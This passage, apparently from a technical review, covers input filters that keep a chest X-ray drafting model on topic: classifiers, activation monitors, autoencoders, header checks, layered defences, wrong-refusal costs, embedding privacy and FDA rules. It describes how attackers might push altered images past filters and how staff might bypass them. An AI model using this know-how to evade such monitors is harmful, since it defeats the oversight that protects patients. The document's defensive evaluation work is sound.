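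The researchers used such pairs to train two kinds of classifier. A bi-encoder converts the system prompt and the user prompt into vectors separately, and a few trained layers then compare them. A cross-encoder processes both prompts as one text, so the vector for a word in one can depend on words in the other. For example, a user might ask a chatbot that answers questions about chest X-rays, "Do I have to take off my necklace?" The question alone is about jewellery, but joint encoding can connect the necklace with the X-ray.

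The table gives results on 17,201 of GPT-4o's pairs, in percent.

| Method | Off-topic prompts caught | Refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 42 | 97 |
| Nearest of six stored prompts | 63 | 94 |
| Cross-encoder without task training | 93 | 53 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95 | 99 |
| Trained cross-encoder | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4o mini labelling each prompt | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to refuse | 97 | 94 |

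The cross-encoder did this well only after training. It took 0.031 seconds per pair on a modest graphics card, compared with 0.027 for the bi-encoder. Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast embedding check first and using the cross-encoder only for uncertain cases.

These figures come from a test with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic prompts. If only 1% of prompts were off-topic, about half of the cross-encoder's refusals would be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test prompts. On prompts written by another model, Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder caught 94% of off-topic prompts and the bi-encoder 90%.

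The bi-encoder may also respond partly to harmful content and miss many harmless off-topic requests. The researchers tested it on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and paired the prompts with randomly chosen jobs. Their description suggests that they did this for the harmless prompts too. If so, most of those were also off-topic, and a topic filter should have flagged them. Yet 84% of the prompts that the bi-encoder flagged were harmful. If the collection has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the bi-encoder flagged only about 16% of the harmless ones.

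### Newer results, including real queries

A 2026 test with real users' queries gave much lower scores. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to guard a bank's chatbot, which answers questions about a cash management product. The training data were 250 real queries and 250 off-topic ones that a language model wrote. A second language model tried to tell the invented queries from real ones, and its explanations helped make the invented ones more realistic.

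The test set had 154 valid queries and 46 off-topic ones, all from real users. The table gives accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its queries that the filter labels correctly with the share of queries given that label that belong to the class. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The last row is calculated from the class sizes.

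| Filter | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Nomic embedding model, trained | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Accept everything | 0.44 | 0.77 |

The best filter was slightly less accurate than one that accepts every query. Its two scores imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 valid ones. One chatbot with a small test set doesn't establish how well such classifiers work in general, but this result is a good reason to distrust a score of 0.99 on invented prompts until the filter has been tested on real ones.

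A large language model given a list of what is permitted can catch more requests that fall outside the list than a smaller model trained on labelled examples. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared the two on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant for 150 permitted purposes, called intents, along with requests that fit none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only the list of intents, caught 86% of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the test, while RoBERTa, the smaller model, caught 58%.

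Part of this gap comes from how readily each model refuses. The F1 scores imply that Claude wrongly refused about 160 of the 4,500 valid requests and RoBERTa about 11. A comparison at the same rate of wrong refusals would be fairer. Claude took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost about 25 cents per 1,000 requests.

Claude's other advantage is that it can work with a new list of intents. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on 75 intents and tested it on the other 75, it got every request wrong, because it could only output labels from its training. Claude scored 94% after receiving the new list. Chua and colleagues' classifiers also avoid RoBERTa's problem, by taking the system prompt as part of their input.

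### Classifiers for images

A hospital can train a classifier to recognise types of X-ray. *X-Ragent* (2026), a system that interprets chest X-rays, runs every image through an existing classifier with four outputs: two kinds of frontal chest X-ray, a side view, and anything that is not a chest X-ray. It uses the result to decide whether to take measurements such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, which are defined for only one of those views. A hospital could use the same kind of classifier to decide whether to run the drafting model.

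Such a classifier needs examples of what to refuse. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) adds a "garbage class" to an X-ray classifier and trains it on X-rays that are irrelevant but similar in structure. Wollek and colleagues' results showed that a filter needs this kind of training to refuse knee X-rays. The classifier needs no text encoder or written descriptions, but it may still classify an image unlike anything in its training, such as a scanned letter, as a chest X-ray.

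A hospital can also train a small classifier on frozen embeddings, which takes less compute than training a network from the pixels. The classifier can only use distinctions already present in the embeddings, whereas a network trained from the pixels can learn new ones if the hospital has enough labelled images.

### Restricting the generative model and its output

The operator can also try to make the generative model refuse off-topic requests without a separate filter. An instruction in the system prompt adds almost no overhead, and GPT-4o followed it well in Chua and colleagues' test. However, *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test in several languages and domains, found that no model it evaluated reliably stayed within its assigned job. Prompts that direct the model back to the query or to its system prompt improved refusal substantially. An operator can also ask a vision-language model to check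 the input image before it writes, but the check depends on the same model that might misread the image.

Training can make the restriction stronger. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on three model families. Training on examples of irrelevant requests and refusals worked best when the examples were diverse. When the examples lacked diversity, Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to disrupt its internal processing of unwanted requests, did quite well. With either method, the operator needs access to the model's weights and has to repeat the training when replacing the model.

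A different method checks each answer with a second model trained only on permitted text. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), this second model, G, is called the guide. If the main model L writes an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x, the system accepts y only if

(1/n) log [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ k

The operator sets k. If the main model assigns an answer a high probability but the guide assigns it a very low one, the ratio is large and the system rejects the answer. It then tries again, up to T times. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so a cleverly worded prompt cannot influence it directly.

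The rule also limits how likely any particular off-topic answer is. Rearranging it gives L(y | x) ≤ exp(kn) G(y) for every answer the system can accept, so the chance of producing y in T attempts is at most T exp(kn) G(y). If the guide gives a 20-token answer a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, then with k = 2 and T = 5, no prompt can raise the chance of that exact answer above about 10⁻⁴². But the limit applies to one exact wording, and many variants of an off-topic answer could together be much more likely. For the hospital, the main weakness is that a false chest report about a knee X-ray is ordinary permitted text, so the guide would give it a high probability.

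### Monitoring the model's internal activity

As a generative model processes a prompt, it produces a vector for each token at each layer. Shaheen and Mendelson use these vectors to recognise off-topic text. Because the filter uses the generator's own vectors, it avoids the disagreements that arise when a filter and a generator use different encoders.

The method first translates each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a layer's activity using a few active features out of roughly 16,000. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as company earnings. For each layer, the filter averages the features over all tokens, discards those that are common in any kind of text, and keeps the ten strongest. This turns the prompt into a sequence of ten-feature sets, one per layer.

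The filter then learns which features usually follow one another from layer to layer, using only permitted text. Let C(i, j) be the number of permitted texts in which feature i is among the ten strongest at one layer and feature j is among the ten strongest at the next. The transition probability is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (Σ_m C(i, m) + αD)

D is the number of features, and α is a small constant that keeps the probability of an unseen transition above zero. For a new prompt, the filter averages −log p(j | i), which measures how surprising a pair of features is, over all 100 pairs between two neighbouring layers. It then averages these values over all pairs of neighbouring layers to get the final score. A high score means the prompt is probably off-topic.

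Suppose feature i was active in 1,000 permitted texts, and feature j followed it in 800 of them. Each text has ten active features at the next layer, so the counts for i add up to 10,000. With α = 0.01 and D = 16,384, the transition has a probability of 800.01/10,163.84, or 0.079, and a surprise of 2.5. A transition that never occurred has a surprise of 13.8. Even a feature that always follows i has a probability of only about 0.1, because it shares the total with nine others. Perfectly typical text therefore scores about 2.3 rather than 0.

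Shaheen and Mendelson compared their filter with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an input is under a language model fine-tuned on permitted text than under the original model. An ordinary but rare word lowers both probabilities, so it has little effect on the ratio. Computing the ratio requires running both models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) points out that the method needs no further training if the operator already has both.

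The table gives AUROCs in percent for two sizes of Gemma-2. In the far tests, the permitted text comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. In the near tests, the permitted and off-topic text come from the same collection. The AG News figures are averages over four tests, each with one permitted news category.

| Off-topic text | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
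|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far: SST-2 | 97.8 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Far: MNLI | 97.0 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Far: RTE | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Far: IMDB film reviews | 91.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 99.5 |
| Near: AG News | 92 | 77 | 85 | 75 |
| Near: ROSTD | 95.3 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Near: SNIPS | 97.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Near: CLINC150 | 73.9 | 86.6 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

The likelihood ratio was better on all the far tests. For film reviews with the smaller model, the transition filter had a false positive rate of 62% at a true positive rate of 95%, compared with less than 1% for the ratio. The transition filter was clearly better on AG News, probably because fine-tuning a model on business news also makes it better at predicting sports news in the same style, which raises the ratio for both.

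Some of the remaining errors on AG News are debatable. When business was the permitted category, the technology articles that best matched it were mostly about company earnings. When technology was permitted, the business articles that got through were often about software and telephone networks. AG News gives each article one category, but an operator might want to accept such articles under either.

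The filter failed most clearly on CLINC150, where the smaller model had a false positive rate of 83%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the features being too coarse. The 150 permitted intents range from banking to car repairs, so they activate a wide variety of features, and out-of-scope requests activate many of the same ones. The larger model reduced the rate to 48%, but it did worse than the smaller one on AG News and SNIPS, so an operator can't assume that a larger model will improve the filter.

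The operator needs access to the model's internal vectors and a sparse autoencoder for each layer, which rules out most models available only through a paid interface. The result depends on the sparse features. In one comparison on AG News, the average AUROC fell from 91% to 75% when the researchers used the strongest raw activations instead. They tested the method only on text, using the two Gemma-2 models, so its performance on X-rays is unknown.

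### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. If it has learned only from chest X-rays, it should rebuild other images badly, so a large error suggests an off-topic image. Salgado-Rivera, Zamora-Zamora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-CXR Inputs via Validation-Calibrated Thresholds in a Three-Level Convolutional Autoencoder*, trained such a network on 78,484 chest X-rays. It compresses the 150,528 values of each image to 6,272. For original values y_i and rebuilt values ŷ_i, the error is

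MSE = (1/N) Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)²

The filter accepts an image if its error is at most 0.00096, a limit that 95% of a separate set of 28,030 chest X-rays met. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 brightness steps out of 255. The method needs no off-topic examples or text descriptions, and the network has only about 26,000 adjustable numbers. Training took 65 minutes on an ordinary processor.

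The filter accepted only 84.6% of 5,606 new chest X-rays, although its threshold should have let through about 95%. Chance can't explain a shortfall this large with so many images, so the new X-rays must have differed systematically from those used to set the threshold, even though both came from the same public collection.

The table gives results for five kinds of off-topic image, with balanced accuracy averaged over chest X-rays and off-topic images.

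| Off-topic images | Wrongly accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dental X-rays | 0 of 517 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet photographs | 24 of 5,606 | 0.92 |
| Breast ultrasound | 14 of 780 | 0.91 |
| Brain MRI | 363 of 5,606 | 0.89 |
| Baggage X-rays | 1,911 of 5,606 | 0.75 |

In their abstract, Salgado-Rivera and colleagues report balanced accuracies above 0.89 and list baggage X-rays among the test sets, yet their filter accepted about a third of the baggage images. They attribute this to how different baggage looks from a chest, but a large difference should make images easier to reject. Perhaps the filter accepted them because baggage X-rays have large smooth areas that almost any autoencoder can rebuild.

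Autoencoders cannot be relied on to rebuild foreign images badly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) analyses cases in which they rebuild foreign inputs well, even inputs far outside their training data. Training rewards the network for rebuilding permitted images but does not penalise it for rebuilding others. A network that has learned to reproduce bone edges and soft grey gradients in chest X-rays may do the same for knee X-rays, which Salgado-Rivera and colleagues did not include in their test.

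### The file and its route

Some filters check a file's format and metadata instead of the image. Hospitals usually store medical images as DICOM files, a standard format that combines the image with a header that has fields for the type of scan, the body part and the view. A filter can reject any file that isn't DICOM or whose header doesn't describe a chest X-ray.

These checks are fast, need no training and are very effective against some errors that embedding filters make. An encoder places CT slices close to chest X-rays even when CT is off-topic, but a slice's header normally identifies it as CT. The first check rejects an ordinary JPEG of a dog, but it also rejects a JPEG of a valid chest X-ray, which might be all that another clinic has sent. *AT-CXR* (2025), a system for prioritising chest X-rays, accepts JPEG and PNG files as well as DICOM and converts DICOM files to PNG. A system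 that does this should check the header before conversion, because the PNG may not keep the header fields.

Headers are often incomplete or wrong. Salgado-Rivera and colleagues describe metadata checks as brittle when images come from several sources, old archives or departments that fill in the fields inconsistently. A header check passes a knee X-ray that staff have labelled as a chest X-ray and wrongly refuses a chest X-ray whose body-part field is empty. Anyone who can edit the file can change its header.

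The operator can make deliberate tampering much harder by having the drafting tool accept images only from the hospital's own X-ray machines or archive, with no upload button. Photos of dogs and images altered on a user's computer then can't reach the tool by the normal route. *AT-CXR* starts processing whenever a new file appears in a certain folder. For a tool built like this, the protection depends on who has permission to add files to that folder.

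A closed route requires the hospital to connect the tool to its imaging systems, and staff can't use the tool for an X-ray that a patient brings on a disc until someone imports the image. Mislabelled knee X-rays still reach the tool, because they come from the same machines as the chest X-rays.

### A knee X-ray and four layers

Because these methods fail for different reasons, a hospital can use several in sequence. The method that needs the least compute should run first, so that the more demanding ones process fewer inputs. *ECHO* (2026), a health assistant, blocks any message that matches its fixed rules and sends only the rest to a trained classifier. If an input has to pass every method, the order doesn't affect which inputs get through.

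Suppose the hospital's tool has four layers: a closed route, a header check, an embedding filter and a classifier trained on X-rays of many body parts. A knee X-ray passes the closed route because it comes from one of the hospital's own machines, and it passes the header check because staff have mislabelled it as a chest X-ray. Only the embedding filter and the classifier can still stop it before the drafting model runs.

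Now consider 1,000 knee X-rays. Suppose 5% have a header that says "chest". The embedding filter accepts 20% of all knee X-rays, and the classifier accepts 10%. Multiplying these rates gives

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1

So it seems that only one knee X-ray in 1,000 would reach the model. But the exact rule for the chance that a header error H, a filter error F and a classifier error C all occur together is

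P(H, F, C) = P(H) × P(F | H) × P(C | H, F)

The last factor is the classifier's error rate on images that have already passed the header check and the embedding filter. This equals the classifier's overall error rate of 10% only if its errors are independent of those made by the earlier layers. Independence is unlikely because the embedding filter and the classifier examine the same pixels, and a dark or badly cropped knee X-ray may be hard for both.

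Suppose a fifth of knee X-rays are difficult in this way, and that within each group the two layers fail independently.

| Knee X-rays | Share of total | Filter accepts | Classifier accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 20% | 60% | 42% | 25.2% |
| Others | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 10% | 5.2% |

The overall error rates are still 20% and 10%, but the classifier accepts 26% of the knee X-rays that pass the filter, so 5.2% get past both layers instead of 2%. If the header errors are unrelated to how difficult an image is, 2.6 knee X-rays in 1,000 reach the model instead of 1. In the worst case, every image that the classifier accepts also passes the filter, and 5 in 1,000 reach the model.

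Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of text monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. Two layers that share an encoder are likely to miss the same requests even more often.

Multiplying the error rates is easier to justify for the header check, because a typing mistake has little to do with how the knee looks. In this example, adding the header check reduces the number of knee X-rays that reach the model from 52 to 2.6. A third check on the pixels with the same 5% error rate might achieve much less, since it could fail on the same difficult images. The header check would be less independent if the hospital had trained its classifier on labels from the same headers, because a consistent labelling mistake could then affect both.

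Wrong refusals accumulate across the layers, as they did across the six rules in Gill and colleagues' gate. If the header check wrongly refuses 2% of chest X-rays, the embedding filter 5% and the classifier 1%, independent errors would add up to a refusal rate of

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 7.8%

Overlapping errors are an advantage for valid images, because fewer are refused in total. Together, the layers would refuse at most 8% of valid chest X-rays, and as few as 5% if their errors overlapped as much as possible.

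The operator can measure the overlap by running every layer on the same set of knee X-rays, without stopping at the first refusal, and counting how many X-rays pass them all. This takes a large set when failures are rare. If none of 300 knee X-rays passes every layer, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 1%.

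## What filter errors mean in healthcare

If between one and five of 1,000 knee X-rays get past all four layers, as in the example above, the harm depends on what the drafting model writes about them and who reads it. Wrongly refusing a chest X-ray does a different kind of harm, because a clinician or patient goes without help the tool could have given.

### From a knee X-ray to a normal chest report

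If hospital staff label a knee X-ray as a chest X-ray and no check stops the image, the model's draft report may read like an ordinary chest report. Someone who reads only the text would then have no reason to doubt it.

A doctor who suspected pneumonia now reads that the lungs are clear. The hospital's system lists the chest X-ray as reported, so staff may not look for the real chest X-ray. A knee fracture may also go unnoticed. If the report ends up in another patient's record, the labelling mistake can harm that patient too.

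A radiologist who opens the image will recognise the knee at once. The error is therefore most dangerous if the radiologist signs the draft without looking, or if the tool sends its text to someone who can't read X-rays. Mix-ups between patients are harder to notice. If staff file one patient's chest X-ray under another patient's name, the draft may describe the image accurately, and an embedding filter can't catch the mistake because the image is in-domain.

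### Whether the model notices

The generative model might catch an invalid image itself, as some models did when they received a photograph of a cat. *MedObvious* tests a related skill with 1,880 tasks. Each task shows a grid of four or nine medical images, and in most grids one image doesn't belong, such as an abdominal X-ray among chest X-rays. In 705 tasks, all the images belong together and the model should report no problem. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 17 models and for human experts.

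| | Average | One image doesn't belong | All images belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 88.4 | 89.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 60.9 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 56.6 | 66.8 | 43.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 49.7 | 44.6 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 49.6 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.0 | 68.9 | 2.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best average of all the models. Qwen3-VL-8B found more of the real mismatches, but it also flagged a mismatch in 97% of the grids that had none. These false alarms are images wrongly marked as out of place, not invented diseases, so a hospital that used the model to screen inputs would constantly see valid ones refused.

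How well a model identifies an odd image also depends on the form of the question. MedGemma 1.5 scored 86% when it could state the position of the odd image in its own words, but 24% when it had to choose the position from a list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 75% when it chose a description of the odd image from a list and 30% when it had to write one. An operator who wants the model to check its own input therefore has to test the exact prompt and answer format the tool will use.

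Comparing images in a grid is different from judging a single upload, and may be harder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84% on the group of tasks that included wrong body parts and wrong views, but only 51% on those with nine images. The test also excluded the largest models of its time, so it doesn't show how current flagship models would perform.

A model may also fail to notice a wrong image because it relies on the text of the question. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the image and 38% without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3% without the image because it usually refused to answer. A benchmark counts those refusals as errors, although a hospital would want a model to refuse when the image is missing.

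Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. It still chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, so it was not answering from the text alone.

A similar experiment on smaller models seems to show much less use of the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a very similar one with a different recorded answer. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones.

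Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers chose the replacements. The recorded answer was for the replacement image's own question, which could differ from the question the model received, so the original answer might still have been correct. In the training collections built this way, some pairs had a cosine similarity of 1.00, so the encoder could hardly tell the two apart.

Their test with scrambled images avoids this problem. On 400 medical questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 57% correctly with the real image and 44% with the image cut into squares and shuffled. A version trained further on medical images and questions scored 59% with the image and 55% without it. The images helped, but much of the accuracy came from the questions. If a drafting model behaves similarly and is asked for a chest report on a knee image, the request may influence its text more than the image does.

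### Checking each sentence against the image

A hospital can also check the finished report for statements that the image doesn't support. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define a visually irrelevant hallucination as a clinical statement that can be checked against the image and that the image either doesn't support or contradicts. The definition excludes omissions. If a model wrote a chest report for a knee X-ray, every statement about the heart and lungs would meet the definition.

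The CLEAR detector splits a report into short statements. For each statement, another model marks the part of the image it seems to describe. CLEAR blurs that part and has the original model generate a new report. If "opacity in the left lung" reappears after the left lung is blurred, the model may not have based the statement on the image. CLEAR also measures how well the image matches the statement before and after blurring, then combines these signals into a risk score.

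A statement that still appears after the blurring can be true. For example, "No pleural effusion" may reappear because it is a standard phrase, even if it is also correct. For chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR's risk score separated unsupported from supported statements with an AUROC of 80% in reports written by MedGemma and 68% in reports written by Qwen.

Zou and colleagues tested only images that were valid for the task. A knee X-ray has no lung for the second model to mark. CLEAR blurs the whole image if the second model marks nothing, but that model might mark part of the knee instead. The method also needs at least one new report for each statement. CLEAR would be more useful for catching false statements about real chest X-rays, which a topic filter is bound to accept.

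### What a wrong refusal costs

There seems to be no published measurement of what clinicians do after a topic filter wrongly refuses an image. However, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, measured how useful AI-drafted reports are, which gives some idea of what clinicians lose when a filter refuses an image. They studied a drafting model in everyday use across a 12-hospital health system, where radiologists used its drafts for 11,980 X-ray examinations.

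Radiologists took an average of 160 seconds to write a report with a draft and 189 seconds without one. Other radiologists reviewed a sample of the reports and found no difference in accuracy. A wrong refusal would therefore add about half a minute, plus the time to read the refusal. Huang and colleagues estimate that the drafts saved a little over 63 hours in five months. A filter that wrongly refused 5% of the X-rays would have reduced that saving by about three hours.

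A filter error could do much more harm if the hospital also uses the drafts to decide which images are urgent. Huang and colleagues tested a system that searched such drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It flagged suspicious cases a median of 24 seconds after the examination, whereas radiologists notified the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and called the patient back six hours later.

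The system ran silently during the study, so clinicians did not see its flags. In a hospital that relied on such flags, a wrongly refused X-ray would not be flagged, and staff might take the lack of a warning as reassurance. A refused image should therefore go to a person and be clearly marked as unread, so that staff don't confuse it with images the system has checked and found unremarkable.

Clinicians who have learned that most refusals are mistakes may also try to get around the filter by cropping the image, saving it again, changing the body part in its header or sending it to a public chatbot. Changing the header makes the header check useless for that image, and using a public chatbot sends patient data outside the hospital. Users of Stable Diffusion advised one another to switch off its safety filter after similar problems, but this is weak evidence about what radiologists would do.

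A hospital can make workarounds less tempting by letting radiologists override a refusal with one click and a short reason. The overrides would also show which valid images the filter tends to refuse. A public service can't offer the same override, because hostile users could use it to bypass the filter.

### Valid images that look abnormal

A filter that measures distance from stored examples may refuse a valid image because the patient's anatomy is unusual. For example, in situs inversus, which affects about one person in 10,000, the organs are mirrored, so a chest X-ray shows the heart on the right. Such an image is still in-domain for a chest X-ray tool.

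The generative model may still misread an image that the filter accepts. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models simple questions about 100 medical images with rare anatomy and 100 with typical anatomy. The models averaged 28% accuracy on the rare anatomy and 71% on the typical anatomy, while three medical students averaged 83% and 91%.

The models often gave the answer that would be right for most people. When a patient had more than five fingers on a hand, they answered five in 74% of cases. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, they reported two kidneys in 96% of cases. Within one model family, accuracy on rare anatomy barely rose with size, from 25.0% at 2 billion parameters to 25.9% at 235 billion. When the researchers offered "Unsure" as an answer, leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare cases.

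Mayer and colleagues did not test filters, so their figures don't show how often a filter would refuse such patients. They do show that a wrong refusal can sometimes protect a patient, because a person then reads an image that the model would probably have misread. But an operator can't rely on a topic filter for this, because its score doesn't measure whether the model can read an image.

A mirrored X-ray of an ordinary patient also shows the heart on the right. The letter that marks the patient's side can help distinguish this mistake from situs inversus. If the filter flags every chest X-ray with the heart on the right, it should send those images to someone who can check the marker and the patient's history, because rejecting them outright would exclude every patient with situs inversus.

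### A direct feed and an upload button

In Huang and colleagues' study, a server received each X-ray from the hospitals' record system as soon as the examination was complete, and the drafts appeared in the radiologists' usual reporting software. This was a closed route like the one described earlier, with no upload button.

The model in that study could also draft reports on knees, because its developers had trained it on X-rays of all body parts. This wider range makes many labelling mistakes less serious than they would be for a chest-only tool, but they can still cause problems because the model also received the name of the examination. If staff had labelled a knee X-ray as a chest, the model would have received an image of a knee with text about a chest. The article does not report how often this happened. Another drawback was that radiologists changed far more of the wording in drafts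 for other body parts than in those for chests.

A public assistant that accepts any image faces different inputs and different readers.

| | Hospital system with a direct feed | Public assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit images | The hospital's machines and staff | Anyone with access |
| Likely off-topic images | Mislabelled X-rays and wrong views | Photos, screenshots, letters and any kind of scan |
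| Other information | Header, order and patient record | Whatever the user types |
| What an attacker needs | A way into the hospital's systems | An upload button |
| Who reads the answer | A radiologist with the image open | Often the patient |
| After a wrong refusal | The radiologist writes the report without a draft | The user may get no answer or try another tool |

The share of uploads that are off-topic can affect both how many off-topic images reach the model and how often the filter's refusals are correct. Suppose the same filter accepts 95% of valid images and 40% of off-topic ones, and that off-topic images make up 0.1% of the hospital's inputs but 30% of the public assistant's. About 0.04% of the images that reach the hospital's model are then off-topic, compared with 15% for the public assistant. But about 84% of the public assistant's refusals are correct, compared with 1.2%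 of the hospital's.

These shares are invented because there seem to be no published counts of what people upload to medical assistants. The comparison also assumes that the filter detects both kinds of off-topic image equally well, but the hospital's few off-topic images will mostly resemble permitted ones, which makes them harder to detect.

Attackers also have more chances with a public assistant. If an altered image has a 1% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The operator can limit attempts and hide the score, which an attacker could use to check whether a change had helped. Neither measure stops an attacker who has a copy of the encoder and can prepare the image offline. In a hospital with a direct feed, an attacker first has to gain access to the archive, and could then do much more harm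 than cause a false draft.

The effect of a filter error also depends on who reads the answer. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a clinician can check a questionable answer against other clinical information, while a patient may rely on it more heavily. Advising the patient to see a doctor may not be enough. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether such a disclaimer makes an answer any less directive.

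### What stored embeddings can reveal

A filter that stores example images keeps an embedding of each one, and its operator may also log the embeddings of new uploads. These lists of numbers don't contain patients' names, but someone could use them to match an anonymous X-ray with its written report.

*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) measures this risk for published X-rays. The attacker has images without names and a separate collection of reports from the same population, embeds both, and compares each image with the reports by cosine similarity. If sex, age group and X-ray view are available for both, the attacker compares only images and reports that agree on all three.

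The attacker can also ignore the doubtful cases. For each image, let s₁ be the highest similarity with any remaining report and s₂ the second highest. The margin is

m = s₁ − s₂

The attacker keeps only the images with the largest margins. The table shows the percentage of the 100 most confident matches that were correct with the medical encoder MedSigLIP and the public ReXGradient-160K collection.

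| Information used | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Encoder only | 2.0 |
| Sex, five-year age group and view only | 25.0 |
| Encoder with sex, age group and view | 67.7 |
| The same, with a larger collection of reports | 37.2 |
| Encoder with sex, age group, view and year | 99.1 |

Filtering by sex, age group and view reduced the number of candidate reports from 24,587 to a median of 327, and adding the year reduced the median to 24. The encoder was more useful within these small groups. When the attacker had to match every image without filtering, it found the right report for at most 0.4% of images.

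The 67.7% applies only to the 100 easiest cases. Among the 1,000 most confident matches, 29% were correct, and the figure was lower in two other collections. The attacker must also already have the reports. A large margin doesn't show whether the right report is among them, because margins were about as large when it was missing as when it was present.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues computed the embeddings from published images and did not test embeddings stolen from a filter. But a thief who knows which encoder the filter uses can run the same attack with a stolen image embedding instead of the image. If the filter's log also records age, sex and date, the thief would have the details that made the attack much more precise.

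A better medical encoder may increase this risk, because capturing more of what radiologists write about makes it more useful to an attacker as well as to a filter. With filtering by sex, age group and view, 29% of the 1,000 most confident matches were correct with MedSigLIP, 9% with BiomedCLIP and 2% with a small general-purpose CLIP.

The simplest protection is to store less. The filter needs an upload's embedding only while deciding whether to accept the upload, so the log can keep the score and the decision instead of the embedding. An operator can also replace the stored examples with their average or with a trained classifier.

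If the filter needs individual examples, a secret rotation offers some protection. A rotation Q turns every vector in the same way and leaves the angles between them unchanged:

cos(Qv, Qe) = cos(v, e)

The filter can therefore compare rotated uploads with rotated examples and get the same scores as before, but a thief who compares the rotated vectors with ordinary report embeddings will get meaningless similarities. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested a related defence on another encoder, BioViL-T, by applying separate random rotations to images and reports. Correct matches among the top 100 fell from 24% to 8%, while a classifier that used only the images worked as well as before. This protection would fail if the thief also obtained enough original images to work out the rotation.

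### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, the FDA judges a medical device in relation to its intended use, such as drafting chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. Mondaq reports that, in the FDA's view, a generative model's open-ended inputs and later changes to prompts, models or guardrails can make it harder to confine a device to that use. An input filter is a guardrail that can narrow what reaches the model, but replacing its encoder or moving its threshold also changes the device.

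In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative medical devices. The agency outlines a way to assess risk by two factors, which National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes as the device's clinical significance and its autonomy. The FDA also suggests testing devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with benchmarks first and then confirmation in clinical use.

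The discussion paper imposes no duties and isn't draft guidance. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received hundreds. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency aims to turn the responses into formal guidance and will apply its existing approach until then. It also mentions a second drafting tool for chest X-rays, Cognita Chest X-Ray, which received a Breakthrough Device Designation in March. This designation does not permit a company to sell the device.

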